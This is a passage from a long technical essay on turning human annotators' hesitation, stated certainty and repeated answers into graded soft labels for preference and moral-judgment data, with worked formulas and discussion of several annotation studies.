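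The last row shows why that reading goes too far. The artificial person applied the same rule every time, for example always favouring whoever had waited longer and looking at other features only to break ties. Models trained on single sessions of this person's answers still gave different answers on more than 11% of pairs, because about 60 answers are not enough to learn the rule exactly. The comparison between people had less of this error, since each of those models was trained on all of a person's sessions. This difference exaggerates how much people disagree with themselves relative to how much they disagree with one another. The direct repeats avoid this problem, and on the most evenly split pair, they suggest that people contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time and one another about half the time.

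A developer who trains a personal model on one session should still be careful. Keswani and colleagues divided people by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Personal neural networks' error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of that error is unavoidable, because if someone randomly picks A 70% of the time, no model can correctly predict more than 70% of their answers.

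### How many repeats a soft label needs

Repeated answers could in principle give a soft label directly. If an annotator picks A seven times out of ten, the label is 0.7. But a few answers give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate.

Suppose an annotator has a fixed probability p of picking A, and each answer is independent of the last. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

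When p is 0.7, the probability that the two answers match is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Someone answering by coin flip would match 50% of the time, so asking the question again only once barely distinguishes these two cases.

| Chance of picking A | Same answer twice | Same answer ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 58% | 3% |
| 90% | 82% | 35% |

Asking ten times helps, but if an annotator's true rate of picking A is 0.7, the standard error of the estimated rate is still √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. In about 15% of such series, the annotator will pick A five times or fewer, and the soft label will show either no lean or a lean towards B. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require asking the question 84 times, and by then the annotator would recognise it however it was disguised.

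Repeats are more practical when a project pools them. If 50 annotators each answer a question twice and 20% of them change their answers, the standard error of that percentage is about six points. This uses 100 answers to estimate how much people in general waver on one question. Asking one annotator 50 different questions twice each gives a usable estimate of how often that annotator wavers. Neither design provides a precise soft label for one annotator on one question, which the kidney example would ideally have.

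Even an exact rate would not be a credence, since people can give the same answer every time without feeling sure of it.

### Memory, learning and changes of mind

Response stability also doesn't reflect the order of the answers. Suppose one annotator picks A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, while another goes back and forth between them. Both are 50% stable, but the first may have changed their mind once. Five As and five Bs can occur in 252 orders, only two of which contain a single switch, so a single switch is unlikely to be chance. A project should keep the dates of all the answers and check for such switches before deriving a label from the rate.

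Most changes don't seem to last. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a third round of the dilemmas, which 241 of the participants completed about a week after the second. The odds that someone changed a rating in this round were about three times as high if they had already changed it between the first two. If people had changed their minds for a reason, their new answers should mostly have stayed the same. Only 16% of people said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People may not know why their answers changed, so this doesn't rule out reasons.

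Random wavering should change labels in both directions about equally often, while learning can shift an annotator's standards, which should change labels mostly in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, an October 2026 study of a stock phrasing in research papers, includes a check for this. It had two annotators label sentences, with 80 hidden repeats, on which they kept 61 and 67 of their labels. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like wavering. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, too few to prove anything. But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels had risen from 5.6% to 10.0% of recent papers between two batches labelled on different days.

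Annotators can also change their answers as they learn a shared standard. When two people rescored 250 texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Treating every change as doubt would have missed this convergence.

Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants in their kidney study relied increasingly on their most important feature over the sessions. These participants may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Their later answers are the better guide in the first case and their earlier ones in the second, but we can't tell which case applies from the choices alone. The participants who were unstable on both measures kept changing the weight they gave to different features. They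 also answered faster than those whose answers wavered but whose fitted models stayed similar, which may mean that some of them weren't thinking very hard.

Memory can hide wavering when people repeat an answer they remember giving. Repeating a question both within a session and several days later can help detect this. If answers match much more often within a session, people may be remembering them, although their views may also have changed over those days. If answers match equally often after both intervals, the changes are more likely to come from doubt or noise that varies from moment to moment.

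People may also change their answers because they have no view on the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. Boerstler and colleagues add that an indifferent person may choose different patients on different days while following a stable policy of treating them as equals. After a changed answer, a short follow-up question could ask whether the annotator has changed their mind, is still unsure or sees no real difference. This would provide evidence that more repeats can't.

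### When earlier answers determine the next question

Some systems save annotators' time by using their earlier answers to choose each new question, a method called active learning. One version picks the pair of options for which its current model of the person predicts closest to a 50/50 choice. The answer is very informative if the person is consistent, but people are least consistent on these pairs.

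In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people answering up to 50 questions and compared two active learning methods with choosing questions at random. One method, Bayesian active learning, tracks many models that could explain the answers and asks the question expected to narrow them down the most. It still learned faster than random questioning when noise affected only the final choice, which made answers to close calls the most erratic. The other method, which looked for the closest call, lost its advantage as the noise grew.

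The results were worse when the weights varied from question to question, as if a person cared more about waiting time in one comparison and about dependents in the next. In most of these simulations, neither active method did much better than asking random questions.

Lasting changes in a person's preferences were a problem when they came late. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method usually recovered within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions had been selected to learn about preferences the person no longer had.

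A system could recover faster by giving recent answers more weight or discarding the first few. That helps if the person has settled on a new view, but if they are only wavering, it throws away useful data and makes the model track their latest answers too closely. An adaptive survey should therefore include some random questions and some disguised repeats. It should discount old answers only when the changes mostly go one way and last.

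## Deciding which hesitation should count

Suppose an annotator takes 28 seconds to choose between the two kidney patients, reports being 60% sure, and picks the other patient a week later. All three signals show hesitation, but the annotator may have been tired or puzzled by the phrase "in remission". In that case, a soft label would teach a model that the moral question was close, even though the annotator never weighed it. Researchers therefore need to find out why people hesitated before changing any labels.

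*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. It concludes that problems that look alike in the finished data often need different remedies. Retraining helps annotators who misapply the instructions, but it can't supply a fact that the item leaves out. For questions that depend on personal values, the paper suggests clearer instructions or better-defined labels. This makes sense if annotators understand "harmful" in different ways, but in a moral dilemma, an instruction such as "always favour the younger patient" would replace the annotators' judgment instead of recording it.

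The table below applies the same approach to hesitation.

| Cause | What would reveal it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close moral conflict | The annotator says that knowing all the facts wouldn't help, and wavers on this item but not on easy ones | Keep the answer and record the doubt |
| Missing facts | The annotator says the facts would settle it, and the doubt shrinks when the project supplies them | Add the facts and ask again |
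| Confusing text | Reading times are long, and a clearer wording removes the hesitation | Rewrite the item and replace the old answers |
| Fatigue | Late in a session, answers become erratic or repetitive, even on easy items | Shorten sessions and repeat the late items another day |
| Caution | The annotator is slow on nearly everything but sure and consistent | Compare times only with the same person's, and don't soften the label |
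| Discomfort | The annotator reports distress but also certainty | Don't soften the label, and let people skip upsetting items |
| No opinion | The annotator says they have no view, or gives wildly different scores to the same trivial item | Offer "no view" as an answer and leave it out of training |

Nobody has tested these checks as a set, and several causes can affect one answer. Some causes, such as fatigue, can also look like confidence. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average length of their runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Tired annotators who repeat a label without thinking may answer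 quickly, so a filter that removes only slow answers could miss theirs.

Annotators can also be cautious for social reasons. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) notes that they often assume the client knows more than they do, and try to judge as the client would. When they hesitate, they may be unsure what the client wants. Project staff can check this by asking annotators whose view they were trying to give.

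### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers don't express a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four categories. The third column shows how they classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same chatbot reply very different scores on separate occasions.

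| Category | Meaning | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The answer reflects confusion, inattention or a faulty task | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen annotators |
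| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | 1 (2%) | Use for training |

The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In each case, one annotator scored the same reply, from the same chatbot to the same prompt, more than once, and the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The non-attitudes include the greeting that one annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. In one case of a constructed preference, an annotator scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind that day. In the only case of a genuine preference, a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and an annotator scored the reply 63 and 85.

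We can learn little about moral questions from the 57% figure. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges. They put none of the other 18 cases in that category, and only four of those involved contested values. They judged cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were always likely to be classified as non-attitudes. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so we can't use the sample to estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

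The most important distinction for moral uncertainty, between constructed and genuine preferences, is hard to draw. An annotator who favours patient A when thinking about age and patient B when thinking about drinking has constructed both answers on the spot, but may also be truly torn. Deleting such answers would remove much of the doubt that soft labels are supposed to capture. It would be better to show the annotator both considerations together and ask again. If the annotator then settles on an answer, the wavering probably came from what they happened to notice. If they're still unsure, the developer should keep that doubt in the dataset.

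### How often similar items get different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for people who gave inconsistent scores to similar items. Besides PRISM, they used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They counted scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

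Neither percentage cleanly measures wavering. For PRISM, an appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs and gives a rate of 54.9%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs one counts. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each with scores from up to 100 people. In four of the seven, the researchers considered one request worse than the other. For example, one request asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the annotator scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, which is reasonable.

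The three pairs that differ only in wording provide a better estimate. On these, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

### When filtering changes the verdict

Removing inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's overall harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators in half by how consistent they were. The less consistent half rated requests an average of 13.2 points less harmful. The researchers report that filtering them out reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

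Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure roughly matches the two counts added together, but a developer who removes the inconsistent annotators would see only the 17 changes.

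"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because nobody rated the same request twice. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. An annotator who gives 90 to every request about self-harm and 40 to every request about privacy has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. An annotator who ignores the theme and scores each request by how dangerous it is has a ratio near 1. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at eleven levels of harm, so the annotator with the higher ratio may have read them more carefully.

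A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove annotators for making distinctions. It would also favour the stricter side of a moral disagreement. The more lenient annotators may be wrong, but the variation in their scores doesn't show that.

Some researchers think existing statistical models can handle the problem by estimating how noisy each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that adding more noise parameters isn't enough, because an answer with no view behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Others expect inconsistencies to average out in large datasets, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors that mostly lean towards leniency won't cancel. They also argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent.

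Another objection to repeating items is cost. By one estimate, repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Few projects repeat items at present. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported whether annotators agreed with their own earlier answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may become less important as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check, and that nobody knows how widespread these problems are. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model. Their results show that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not whether the changed labels are better.

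### Doubtful people and open questions

Even if a project could show that an annotator hesitated over a close moral conflict, the hesitation would be a fact about the annotator, not about the moral question. Someone may need a minute to multiply 17 by 24, but that doesn't make the answer less certain. Similarly, a person may waver over a moral question because they haven't yet heard a decisive argument. Quick answers have the same limitation, since many eighteenth-century slave owners would have defended slavery without hesitation.

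Speed can be a poor guide to accuracy even when a question has a known answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting annotations suggested by an AI system averaged 55 seconds per item whether their answer was right or wrong. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although a positive association appeared when the analysis divided people's times into quartiles.

People may also answer a moral question quickly because they think it's wrong to consider the alternative. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred value against another. In the experiment mentioned earlier, on how people judge those who find a choice easy or hard, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager who could save a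 five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another boy needed the same liver. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others that he thought about it for a long time. They rated his decision, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

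| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a slow, difficult one |
|---|---|---|
| A child or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child or another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

In the taboo version, participants objected to long deliberation even when Robert saved Johnny. Their outrage averaged 1.51 when he decided quickly and 3.43 when he decided slowly. Someone who shares this attitude has a reason to answer at once, without asking what else the money could do. A developer who sees the quick answer can't tell whether the person considered the other side.

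Taboos also vary between communities. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as body organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly bothered. A developer who recruited mostly from one of these groups might mistake its taboos for settled moral questions.

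A firm refusal may not last, either. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An annotator's easy choice between a life and money becomes hard if they learn that the million dollars would buy equipment to save other children, because they are now choosing between lives.

People also treat speed as evidence about character. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, told 119 people about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly, and Nate decided after long deliberation. Some participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and others that both kept the money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Justin's certainty at 6.2 and Nate's at 2.3. Participants thought Justin was the better person when both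 men handed the wallet in and the worse one when both kept the money.

In a second experiment, 553 students read about a mother whose wealthy employer offered to triple her salary if he could adopt her son. She suspected his motives. Students judged her more harshly if she accepted in three seconds than if she accepted after three days. They also thought slightly better of a quick refusal than a slow one, but that difference was only marginally significant.

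Both experiments measured what observers infer, so they don't show that quick decision-makers are more certain. A developer who gives quick answers labels with less uncertainty makes the same inference as the participants. That inference may often be right, but Justin seemed certain even when he stole the money, so seeming certain doesn't show that a choice is good. If a developer also assumes that quick annotators have better values, the dataset will favour whatever those annotators find obvious.

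### Labels that describe people

A developer could reply that a label is supposed to describe human judgment, not moral truth. Li and colleagues take this approach, telling participants to rate harm according to their own values and treating disagreement as information about people. This reply is sufficient if the model is meant to predict how people will react, or to find contested requests and send them to a human reviewer. A label of 0.6 can then accurately describe a group even if the whole group is mistaken. The developer still has to remove hesitation caused by fatigue or confusing text, and to say whose judgment the label describes.

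Recording annotators' hesitation accurately isn't enough when the label determines what the model should do. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators may not know enough about nuclear reactors to judge how dangerous a technical request is. If most of them hesitate, a soft label records that correctly, but a chatbot that treated instructions for sabotage as a borderline case would be dangerous. A developer who wants a model to act on people's doubt needs some reason to think the doubt reflects the strength of the arguments. It would help to know that people who understand the facts and have heard good arguments on both sides are still unsure.

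Even if moral truth depends on human attitudes, as some philosophers hold, an annotator's hesitation may be a poor signal of moral uncertainty. Many of these philosophers mean the attitudes people would have after informed reflection, and a tired annotator's hesitation is weak evidence of those.

### Fairness to slower annotators

People may take longer to answer for reasons unrelated to moral doubt, such as reading in a second language, having dyslexia, using a screen reader or finding a mouse hard to control. If a project treats slow answers as less certain, these people's views will have less influence on the model.

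Comparing each answer with that person's usual response time corrects for someone who is equally slow on everything, but not for the extra seconds a second-language reader spends on an idiom such as "pull the plug". Those seconds will look like doubt about the question. Researchers can reduce the problem by using plain wording and letting people work in their strongest language. They should also check whether some items slow down one language group much more than another.

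Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in annotators' consistency. This is mildly reassuring, but the traits in their PluriHarms model didn't include first language or disability. Lichtenstein and colleagues raise a related concern about people who refuse to answer. A badly phrased or needlessly complex question may exclude people who would otherwise have answered, and deleting their refusals would hide the exclusion.

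### Timing, pay and consent

Timing rules can also change how people work. Some clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, approve work only if its completion time falls within a set range. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) asked workers how such rules affected them. The answer options included doing other things to fill the time and thinking longer about each response. If workers do either, their response times partly reflect the approval rule.

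Annotators may also adjust their speed to make a good impression. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) describes earlier research in which people made cooperative decisions faster when others could observe them. Given the reactions to Robert, annotators who know about the timer might rush through taboo trade-offs and linger over tragic ones. A project that treated those times as a measure of doubt would instead be measuring how annotators want to be seen.

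Pay can make these problems worse. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement among annotators as error and refused to pay many of them, although unclear instructions or missing information were more likely to be the cause. A project should keep pay independent of speed and doubt, and should pay even for answers it later discards. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty.

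Timing annotators secretly would be unfair, even though telling them about the timer may distort their behaviour. A detailed log can reveal that someone is ill, exhausted or disabled, and combined with the answers, it can also suggest which moral convictions that person doubts. Annotators should know in advance what the site records, who will see it and when the project will delete it, and they should be able to refuse timing without losing the work. The site can also collect less, for example by storing the length of each pause instead of every mouse movement.

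### Discarding, down-weighting or keeping the answer

Suppose 100 annotators choose between the kidney patients. Sixty answer without hesitation, and 48 of them pick A. The other 40 hesitate and split evenly.

| Treatment of hesitant answers | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Keep them | 68% |
| Count each as half an answer | 72.5% |
| Discard them | 80% |

If the 40 people hesitated because they were torn, 68% describes the group correctly, and discarding their answers makes the question look more settled than it is. If they answered at random because the page was confusing, and would otherwise have answered like the others, 80% is the better estimate. A project can't tell from the numbers alone which treatment is right, so it should discard an answer only when it has evidence of a cause such as confusion or having no opinion. Even then, it should keep the original record in case that diagnosis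 is wrong.

Down-weighting looks like a sensible compromise when the cause is unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each answer's loss by a weight:

total loss = sum of (weight × loss for that answer).

Down-weighting reduces the influence of unreliable answers, but the model doesn't learn from it that a choice was close. If an example has one hard label for A and a weight of 0.5, its gradient is half as large but still moves the model towards complete confidence in A. To represent the annotator's doubt, the developer has to change the label itself.

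## Turning the signals into graded labels

Suppose the annotator who took a minute over the two kidney patients picks A and reports being 70% sure. A developer can turn this into a soft label with 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. Training then tries to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

loss = −t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P)

Here t is the target for A and P is the model's probability for A. When t is 1, the second part disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary loss for a hard label.

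Each training step changes the gap between the two options' scores in proportion to t − P, so the gap widens when P is below the target t and narrows when P is above it. The table compares a target of 1 with a target of 0.7.

| Score gap in favour of A | P | Push with target 1 | Push with target 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.12 | −0.18 |
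| 4 | 0.98 | +0.02 | −0.28 |

An undecided model moves towards A under both labels, but two and a half times as fast under the hard one. At a gap of 2, the hard label still widens the gap, while the soft label narrows it.

The loss for a soft label never reaches zero. With a target of 0.7, its minimum is 0.61, the label's entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that any loss above the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label's, and it is zero only when they match.

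### What a vote share hides

Most published soft labels are vote shares, which can't distinguish a group of torn people from a divided group.

A standard formula separates these cases. Let p be one person's chance of answering A, and let m be the average of p across the group. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the answers is

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between people.

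The first part comes from individuals wavering and the second from disagreement between people.

| Group | Vote share for A | Within people | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn (p = 0.5) | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half are sure of A and half of B | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.2 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

One answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these groups, and this is the main gap that hesitation signals could fill. The most direct way to fill it is to ask each person the same question more than once. Someone with a given p changes their answer between two askings with probability 2p(1 − p), so the within-person part of the variance is half the average rate of change. For the most evenly split kidney pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study, the within-person part is about 0.10 of the total variance of 0.25, which is the two fifths mentioned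 earlier.

Asking people the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal doubt that leaves their answers unchanged. If ten people each have a credence of 0.6 in A and always choose A, every p is 1 and both parts of the variance are zero. Using their stated credences in place of p in the same formula gives an average of 0.6, a within-person variance of 0.24 and a between-person variance of zero. Storing both the average credence and the spread between people would preserve the distinction between individual doubt and disagreement, which a single soft label would lose.

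*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) broadens this split by dividing the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, each annotator's general tendencies, each annotator's consistent interpretation of a particular item, and temporary influences such as fatigue. Separating the last two requires the same person to judge the same item more than once.

Chew and colleagues tested part of the framework on 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other and explained why. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When only labels that annotators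 later rejected themselves counted, errors varied more between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Four people are too few to estimate the 1.19 well, and the task didn't involve moral judgment. Still, the results show that whether the variation seems to come from the items or the annotators depends on whether labels are checked against the group's answer or the person's own.

Vote shares also contain sampling error. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) handles this by replacing the single soft label with a distribution over possible soft labels, which narrows as votes come in. For a question with two answers and no prior information, three votes out of five for A give an estimate of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Sixty out of 100 give 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The method treats all answers as independent, so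 it would count ten answers from one person as answers from ten people. That is harmless for the paper's images of street scenes, but in a project that asks the same person a moral question several times, it would mix up variance within one person's answers with variance between people.

### From a repeat rate to a probability

Few projects can repeat every question, but a small set of repeats can show what annotators' words mean. Setting the chance of giving the same answer twice, p² + (1 − p)², equal to an observed repeat rate r and solving for the larger value of p gives

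p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 58.6% for "slightly better" and 73.9% for "much better", which the formula converts to about 0.71 and 0.85. A developer might use 0.71 as the target for every "slightly better" answer in a larger dataset.

The conversion assumes, among other things, that the two answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will repeat it more often, which makes p too high. A lasting change of mind makes p too low.

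The formula also assumes that every answer in a category has the same p. Suppose half of the "slightly better" answers are coin flips and the other half have p = 0.9. The repeat rate is then 66%, which the formula converts to 0.78, although the average p is only 0.70. Mixed categories always make the estimate too high.

Finally, the formula allows only two answers, but these participants could also say that the replies were about the same. Twelve of the 29 "slightly better" answers didn't repeat. If six of those people had switched to "about the same" and the developer left out those answers, 17 of the remaining 23 would match, or 73.9%, the same rate as for "much better".

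The sample is also tiny. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the repeat rates give a p of 0.50 to 0.85 for "slightly better" and 0.72 to 0.91 for "much better". Even these ranges are too narrow, because they ignore that all 75 answers came from ten people. The figures illustrate the conversion, but anyone using it should first collect their own repeat answers on moral questions.

### Counting the same doubt twice

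Even a correct p can produce the wrong label, because the 0.71 applies to the option a person usually favours, and they may have picked the other one on any given occasion.

Suppose an annotator judges 100 nearly identical pairs and has a 71% chance of choosing A each time. With hard labels, about 71 rows favour A and 29 favour B, so a model that treats the pairs alike will learn 0.71, which is correct. If the developer instead puts 0.71 on whichever option the annotator picked, the average target for A is

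0.71 × 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.29 = 0.59.

The annotator's wavering was already in the data as conflicting answers, and softening each answer added it again.

An annotator can be unsure and still give the same answer every time. If they always pick A but have a credence of only 0.7 in it, hard labels teach the model certainty, while soft labels teach it 0.7. Softening also helps when a large model memorises each row separately, because conflicting answers then never average out. A developer who wants to predict people's answers can try several amounts of softening and keep the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to answers it hasn't seen. This test can't show how much softening would match an annotator's credence, because certainty would score best for an annotator who always picks A.

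### Stated strength as a margin

Some developers use stated strength without converting it to a probability. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which some prompts produce noisier choices than others:

P(A over B) = sigmoid((score A − score B) / noise).

A score gap of 1 with a noise level of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and so does a gap of 3 with a noise level of 3. A soft label of 0.73 therefore can't show whether an annotator had a weak preference or expressed a strong one inconsistently.

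Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It requires the preferred reply to lead by a margin that grows with the stated strength of the preference, and minimises

loss = log(1 + e^(−(gap − margin) / noise)).

With a noise level of 1 and a gap of 2, the push towards a wider gap is 0.27 for a slight preference with a margin of 1 and 0.73 for a strong one with a margin of 3. Even a slight preference never narrows the gap, whereas a soft label of 0.7 would. Margins are therefore better suited to representing preference strength than doubt.

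Khorasani and colleagues estimate the noise from the prompt. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of replies, and one comparison isn't enough to show how noisy a prompt is, so they fit a single network across all the prompts. They warn that its estimates may reflect unclear instructions or errors in their auxiliary models as well as annotators' uncertainty. Their best version beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of general chatbot prompts, as judged by a reward model. That version also corrected for the length of replies, so the result doesn't show how much the stated strengths contributed.

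### Combining the signals

A project may have response times, certainty ratings and a few repeated items for the same annotator. The simplest way to combine these signals is to calibrate the first two against the repeats. The developer can fit a logistic regression on the repeated items, using certainty and adjusted response time to predict whether a person will give the same answer again, and then apply it to the remaining items. If response time doesn't help the prediction, its coefficient will be close to zero. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a related method for text, which calibrates each annotator's confidence ratings, converts the answers to soft labels and then merges them.

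The drawback is that repeated answers become the standard for every other signal. An annotator who reports a credence of 0.6 but never changes their answer will get a label close to 1. A developer who wants labels to represent moral uncertainty should base them on stated certainty and use the repeats to find annotators whose ratings are uninformative.

A joint latent-variable model instead assumes a hidden quantity behind all the signals. Let u be how strongly an annotator leans towards A on one question. A simple version would be:

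chance of answering A = sigmoid(u)

log of response time = annotator's usual pace + effect of text length − k × |u| + noise

stated certainty = annotator's usual rating + c × |u| + noise

Fitting the equations together estimates u for each answer, along with k and c, which determine how much each signal counts. This handles missing data well, since an answer without a response time still has a rating. But if someone follows a fixed rule while doubting it, their answers imply a large u and their ratings a small one. The fitted value will fall between the two and describe neither. Adding a second hidden quantity for doubt would solve this but require more data.

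The best-known latent-variable model for annotation, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, makes the stronger assumption that each item has one true label, and it estimates how reliably each annotator reports that label. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses a variant to produce probabilistic labels for the moral content of tweets and Reddit comments. Each probability is an estimate that the label is correct, not the share of annotators who chose it. If every annotator is right 80% of the time and ten of them split six to four, the probability that the majority is right is 94%. With a 60 to 40 split among 100 annotators, it is practically 100%. On a moral question that divides people, such a model would turn a lasting disagreement into near-certainty and give the minority low reliability estimates.

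Developers can also keep the signals apart by training the model to predict the answer and the hesitation as separate outputs. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) did this with disagreement between annotators in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. One part of their system predicts the label, another predicts how ambiguous people will find the text, and the total loss adds the errors of both. On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output of one version had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble of five models whose uncertainty came from their predictions alone. The advantage was smaller on a dataset of emotions (0.18 against 0.11). "Unknown" may also be easy to predict if it often means that a review didn't mention the food or the service.

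Separate outputs seem the safest way to use response time, because a misleading time then can't change the model's answer to the moral question. The developer still has to decide what to do with the second output. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to a person.

Recording what annotators do when they take a long time to respond would also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked people's reading as they compared chatbot replies. Annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the replies at least twice (p = 0.002), while those who agreed were more likely to re-read (p = 0.001). Both behaviors take extra time, so total response time alone can't distinguish possible indecision from care. The study compared different people's answers, so it doesn't show that anyone who went back and forth felt unsure.

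### Weighting an answer and softening it

Hesitation can also set each answer's weight in training. As the kidney example showed, a low weight on a single hard label slows training but doesn't change the result it converges to. When several people answer the same question, weights change that result, but differently from soft labels.

In the table below, sure annotators have a credence of 1 in their answer and torn annotators have 0.6. The weighted column gives a sure answer a weight of 1 and a torn answer a weight of 0.2. The softened column averages everyone's credence in A.

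| Ten annotators | Target for A with weights | Target for A with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| All are torn and pick A | 100% | 60% |
| Six are sure of A, four are torn and pick B | 88% | 76% |
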